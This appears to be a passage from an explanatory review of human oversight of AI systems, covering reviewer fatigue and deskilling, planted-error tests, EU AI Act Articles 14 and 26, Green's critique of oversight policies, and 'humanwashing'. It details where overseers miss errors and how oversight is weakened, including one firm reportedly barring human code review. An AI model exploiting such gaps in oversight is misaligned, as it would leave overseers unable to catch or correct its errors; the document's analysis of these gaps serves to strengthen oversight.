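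Developers interviewed or surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) say that review fatigue can lead to shallow or skipped reviews. They blame the fatigue on larger and more numerous pull requests, pressure to be productive, and authors who take too little responsibility for AI-written code. One company, StrongDM, has dropped human review and tells its agents that people must not review the code.

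### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". The claim covers both a short-term loss of attention and a lasting loss of ability, and the evidence for these two effects is not equally strong.

The evidence for lost attention is fairly good. It includes the older experiments on vigilance and two studies that Budzyń and colleagues cite. In one, endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used AI, and in the other, physicians reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their own study had become less motivated and focused when working without AI. That seems more plausible than a loss of skill, since the doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience and the drop appeared within months.

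Evidence for lasting loss is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on developers' own accounts and on a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. Neither measures whether someone has become worse at catching an agent's errors. Much of their evidence concerns people who use AI to do a task rather than supervise it. A person who actively looks for errors gets practice at finding them, so Bainbridge's argument applies most strongly to overseers who have little to do but wait or click.

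One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This difference is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt.

A better test would randomly assign people to work with or without AI for several months, then remove the AI and measure their performance repeatedly. If those who had used AI recovered within a day or two, they had stopped paying attention, but if they needed weeks of practice to recover, they had lost skill.

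### When lost skill does no harm

Losing a skill may not matter if nobody needs it again. Suppose a clinic performs 1,000 colonoscopies a year and its AI is out of order for 20 of them. If the doctors' unaided detection rate has dropped by six percentage points, they will find adenomas in about one fewer patient during those 20 examinations. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, the doctors would find adenomas in about 79 more patients during the other 980 examinations. Even if the true benefit were a tenth of that, the clinic would still find adenomas in more patients over the year than if it had never used AI.

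The calculation changes if the clinic also relies on its doctors to catch the AI's mistakes, because then they need the skill in every examination. The reviewer from the override example raised an 80 percent accurate system to 82.4 percent by overriding 40 percent of its wrong answers. If that share fell to 25 percent and her other rates stayed the same, her overrides would no longer improve accuracy. An organisation can therefore let a skill go only if it has another way to find the system's errors.

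New staff who train with AI may also never learn the skill. A doctor whose skill has faded can probably relearn it faster than a beginner can learn it, and if everyone in a department has always worked with AI, nobody there can teach it.

### Remedies tested and proposed

Few researchers have tested remedies on people who supervise AI over long periods, so the best evidence comes from studies of learning. Li and colleagues cite research in which unrestricted access to a language model improved people's performance during practice but worsened it afterwards, while an assistant designed to keep them thinking avoided much of the harm. In Anand and Idan's experiment, giving beginners a map of the topics to study made their results less uneven. Asking people to explain their reasoning to an assistant is still only a proposal, because the Othello players who did this chose to do it themselves.

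Regular work without AI is the most obvious protection against deskilling. Bainbridge proposed that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impossible. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task unaided. But the Polish doctors did 47 percent of their examinations in the second period without AI, and their detection rate still fell. Either that much practice wasn't enough, or something other than lack of practice caused the drop.

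Another proposal is to ask people for fewer but more demanding checks. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, while software checks whatever doesn't require judgement. The company in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* tried something similar late in the study by sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Many pull requests then spent less time waiting for human review, but shorter waits don't show whether the remaining human reviews caught more errors.

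Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's output. A supervisor who misses several could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. Planting errors makes faults less rare and lets an organisation measure the share that a reviewer catches, which it needs to know anyway. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operator alert, because the operator would stop trusting it. Telling people afterwards which errors were planted might avoid this, and would give them the feedback that real faults seldom provide.

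Breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts are also only proposals for people who supervise AI agents, though the half-hour limit on vigilance gives some reason to expect them to help. Supervisors would still need practice to regain lost skills, because these measures can restore only attention.

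## Human oversight as a safety requirement

Employers can choose whether to plant test errors or rotate the people who supervise their AI systems. But Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, will soon require effective human oversight for uses the EU classes as high-risk, such as hiring or access to essential services.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14*, a web page with the law's text as of 27 July 2026, sets out duties that fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops a system or puts it on the market. The provider has to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In particular, overseers must be able to

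- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop.

If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, two competent people must also confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

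The organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, chooses the overseers. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support. Hallsworth, in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, complains that the Act ignores whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job. This criticism is unfair about skills, because Article 26 covers them, but it cannot ensure that overseers stay attentive for a whole shift.

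These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives new start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that have their own safety rules. The Commission's text shows no change to the wording of Article 14.

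The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", which suggests that a person must take part in each decision. Article 14 instead requires that someone be able to override the system, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out, and that the oversight be effective. Baum and Laux note that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody has a correct answer for what counts as "safe enough". *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the abilities listed in Article 14 assume a form of control that is hard to establish over AI agents. For example, a stop button does little good if the agent has already sent a payment.

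### The argument that a reviewer makes a system safe

The argument has four premises.

1. The reviewer has the information needed to judge the output.
2. The reviewer notices when the output is wrong.
3. The reviewer is free to act.
4. The reviewer's action is better than what the system would have done.

Article 14's list of abilities roughly covers information, noticing and freedom to act. It omits the last premise, although the general requirement that oversight be effective may imply it. An overseer could have every ability on the list and still replace more right answers than wrong ones.

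Experiments cast doubt on three of the premises. Reviewers often lack the information they need. Language models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than people who read the models' explanations did. Reviewers also miss errors. Physicians who had taken a course on evaluating AI output still scored 14 points lower when ChatGPT's advice contained planted mistakes, and approval fatigue makes careful checking less likely. Nor do reviewers always act better than the system. Under the override formula, the same reviewer can improve a weak system and worsen a strong one, and in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two did better alone.

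The experiments are less informative about freedom to act, because participants can usually reject the AI's answer without penalty. At work, a reviewer may have a quota to meet, or a manager who wants a written reason for every override but not for an approval. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody oversee a system if they benefit from the approval of its output, and that employers drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

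An organisation therefore can't assume that the premises hold for its own reviewers and system, although none of this proves that human review fails everywhere.

### Green's criticism of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. People can't reliably do what the policies expect of them, and the policies still make faulty algorithms look acceptable. The second flaw is more serious, because an agency that couldn't defend an algorithm on its merits can instead promise that a person will make the final decision.

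In *Loomis* (2016), one of Green's cases, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computed risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disregard it. That safeguard works only if judges can recognise a bad score. In another case Green cites, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Green argues that oversight policies help agencies and vendors avoid accountability by shifting blame to the operator, who usually had no say in adopting the system.

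Much of the evidence available to Green concerned simple risk scores, but later experiments with language models also found that people miss errors. The claim that oversight policies help bad algorithms get adopted is harder to test, because it implies that some agencies would have rejected an algorithm if they couldn't promise human review. Court rulings and public statements show that officials used that promise as a justification, but not how often it changed a decision.

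### The policing dilemma

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that language models undermine human review even when the reviewer is skilled and attentive. With older systems built for one task, the person and the machine did different jobs. For example, a facial recognition program might report a likely match, and an officer who knew that the suspect had been in another city could reject it without having to compare the faces.

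A language model that summarises a case file does analytical work that the police officer would otherwise do. To find a mistake in the summary, she has to know what a correct one would contain. Either she already knows this and didn't need the model, or she has to read the file herself and the model has saved her no work. Relins and Birks conclude that a police force can get the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes oversight.

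The dilemma is most convincing for omissions. Suppose a model reduces 200 pages of witness statements to two. If each sentence in the summary cites a page, the officer can check those sentences fairly quickly. But she has to read all 200 pages to find out whether the summary leaves out a witness who contradicts the others.

The dilemma is weaker where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a route through a maze or a proof in Lean. It also applies only when the aim is to save work, so people could still use AI to improve accuracy. An officer could write her own summary first and then check the model's version for anything she missed. That would take longer than working alone, but she might make fewer mistakes.

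Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers can evaluate them on specific police tasks. They would prefer a tool built for one task where it would do the job. Their paper, which hasn't yet been peer reviewed, reports no measurements of officers at work. A trial could measure how much time checking takes and how many errors it catches.

### Humanwashing

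*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticizes those who advertise a "human in the loop" to make an AI system seem safe without explaining what the person does. The practice is similar to greenwashing, in which companies exaggerate their environmental record.

They argue that European law has rewarded vague claims of this kind. Some GDPR protections apply only to decisions made without human involvement, so companies have a reason to say a person took part. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have added another reason by excluding systems in which a person played a role, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. Britain's data protection regulator insists that human input must be "meaningful", but Wilson and colleagues find that suppliers and researchers rarely explain how to achieve this.

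They suggest asking whether the person helps train the system or takes part in its decisions, what effect the person has, and what evidence supports the claim. They think the claim is probably humanwashing if the person takes part in decisions but has no evident effect.

This is a good test of an advertisement, but failing it doesn't prove an intent to mislead. A hospital may believe that its doctors catch the model's mistakes without ever having measured whether they do. Wilson and colleagues show that companies have a motive to exaggerate, but don't count how many do.

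### Responsibility, local knowledge and appeals

The critics mostly judge oversight by whether it prevents errors, but its defenders also value it for other reasons. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) mentions dignity, legitimacy and accountability, and adds that people trust a system more when they know a person is involved. That trust is a benefit only if the person makes a difference, and otherwise it makes humanwashing profitable.

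One defence of human oversight is that somebody has to answer for a decision that harms people, and a machine can't. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes two conditions that philosophers have set for this kind of responsibility. Tracking requires the system's behaviour to respond to human reasons, and tracing requires that behaviour to lead back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. Someone who has five seconds to approve each case hardly meets the tracing condition, so a signature alone doesn't make that person responsible. The manager who chose the system and set the pace may be a better candidate. This argument therefore supports oversight by people with real control and counts against the kind that Green criticises.

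People can also supply facts that the system lacks. A benefits officer may know that an applicant missed a deadline because she was in hospital. Most experiments don't allow for such private knowledge. Hallsworth gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 saw alarms reporting an American nuclear attack and correctly judged them false. His case shows how much can depend on someone who knows that the instruments may be wrong, though a single success can't establish how often overseers are right.

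Some decisions also require a value judgement, such as whether the applicant's reason is good enough to excuse her. Two conscientious officers might disagree, and an accuracy test would have to count one of them as wrong.

Reviewers can spot mistakes more easily in appeals than in routine checks. The person appealing supplies new facts and a reason to suspect a mistake, so the reviewer doesn't have to find one rare error among hundreds of sound decisions. But people can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal, so Article 26 requires deployers to tell them when a high-risk system on the Act's list makes or assists decisions about them. Even then, people who lack time or confidence may not appeal, so only some errors get reviewed this way.

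### Systems with the wrong aim

A person may also stop a system that does exactly what its designers intended, because the intention was wrong. Accuracy on cases with known answers can't measure this benefit, because that same intention determines which answers count as correct.

Suppose a benefits office trains a system on its past decisions and tests it on other decisions from the same years. The office used to reject people without a fixed address, and nobody noticed that this was unjust. The system learns to do the same and agrees with the recorded decisions in 98 percent of 1,000 test cases. A reviewer then approves 20 applicants whom the system had rejected for this reason, and changes nothing else. All 20 approvals count as mistakes because they differ from the recorded decisions, so accuracy falls to 96 percent. Under the override formula, she has overridden right answers, and each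 further correction of this kind would lower her score again.

An office that knew a rule was unjust could correct the answers, but it could also correct the system. A human reviewer is most valuable when nobody has yet recognised the problem. An experimenter could give people a system with a deliberately bad goal and see whether they object. This would measure whether they notice that kind of fault, but not how often real systems have such faults or how much harm people would prevent by stopping those systems in time.

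The benefit of oversight has limits, even if nobody can measure it precisely. The reviewer who lowered a system's accuracy from 95 percent to 91.9 percent would add 3,100 errors over 100,000 decisions a year. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance each year that the system's aim is wrong in a way that would spoil 50,000 decisions, and that she would have a one in two chance of noticing early enough to prevent them all. On average, she would prevent 0.05 × 0.5 × 50,000, or 1,250, bad decisions a year, fewer than she adds.

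These numbers are invented, but they show why it is worth separating the power to stop a system from the power to override each decision. A supervisor who could stop the system but not override individual decisions would avoid the 3,100 errors. She would need to see enough complaints, appeals and individual cases to recognise that the system had a bad aim, and she would need the authority to act.

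### Testing oversight and requiring proof

The most direct remedy is to test people and the system together before deployment. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that compliance tests will range from checklists to experiments. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists. In an experiment, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they detected errors, intervened when necessary and overrode bad decisions correctly. Such experiments require expertise in running studies with people, which many companies lack.

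There is strong evidence that testing people and AI together reveals hidden problems. In the study by Bean and colleagues, a model's exam score barely predicted how well people did with it. But this doesn't show that legally requiring such tests would make deployed systems safer.

A useful test also needs enough errors. If a reviewer catches 10 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to 40 to 60 percent. If the system errs once in 1,000 cases, collecting 100 natural errors would take about 100,000 cases, so in practice testers have to plant them. Reviewers may then look harder than they do in ordinary work, where errors are rare.

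Behaviour can also change after the test. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits. Organisations would therefore have to repeat the test. Mitchell and colleagues add that, for AI agents, nobody can list every possible sequence of actions in advance, and that testing many steps costs far more than testing single answers.

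Green would go further and require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works, before adopting it. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could proceed only with approval. This would prevent an agency from using an untested reviewer to excuse its use of an algorithm. Green bases the case for this proposal on the failures of existing policies, so it is unclear how well the proposal would work in practice.

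A regulator could apply such a rule without deciding what is "safe enough". It could at least reject oversight that produces worse results than the system alone, unless the agency showed some other benefit. But Relins and Birks see no agreed standard for judging open-ended reports written by a language model, so a strict demand for proof there would amount to the pause they want. Yet while a hospital waits for proof, its doctors will keep missing whatever they miss now.

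### Fewer reviews and automated checks

Reviewing fewer cases leaves more time for each one. The best support comes from experiments in which software chose the cases, such as the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Hallsworth describes a survey of 1,488 workers in which those who did a lot of AI oversight reported 12 percent more mental fatigue. That fits the case for lighter workloads, but a survey can't show that the oversight caused the fatigue.

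Reviewing only the cases where a system is unsure misses its confident errors, and a case's importance can be hard to judge in advance. Relins and Birks give the example of an incident summary that looks like routine paperwork until a supervisor uses it to decide whether someone at risk needs protection. An organisation that reviews selected cases should therefore also check a random sample of the rest to learn what its selection misses.

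The AI Act requires two people to verify each biometric match separately. If each would wrongly confirm 30 percent of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 9 percent would get past both. Verifying separately stops one person from copying the other, but the same misleading photographs could still fool both, and then the figure would stay close to 30 percent.

Automated checks can handle the parts of oversight that don't require judgement. For instance, Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary of its work with the log of what it did. Such checks work best where exact rules determine whether the work is correct, as with proofs in Lean. Elsewhere, the evidence for them is weaker. In a single trial, ratings from other language models helped physicians resist planted errors. Relins and Birks cite a study in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often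 still unfit for use.

Software also can't judge whether a system's aim is wrong. If the benefits office based an automated check on its old rules, the check would flag every approval the reviewer had given to an applicant without a fixed address.
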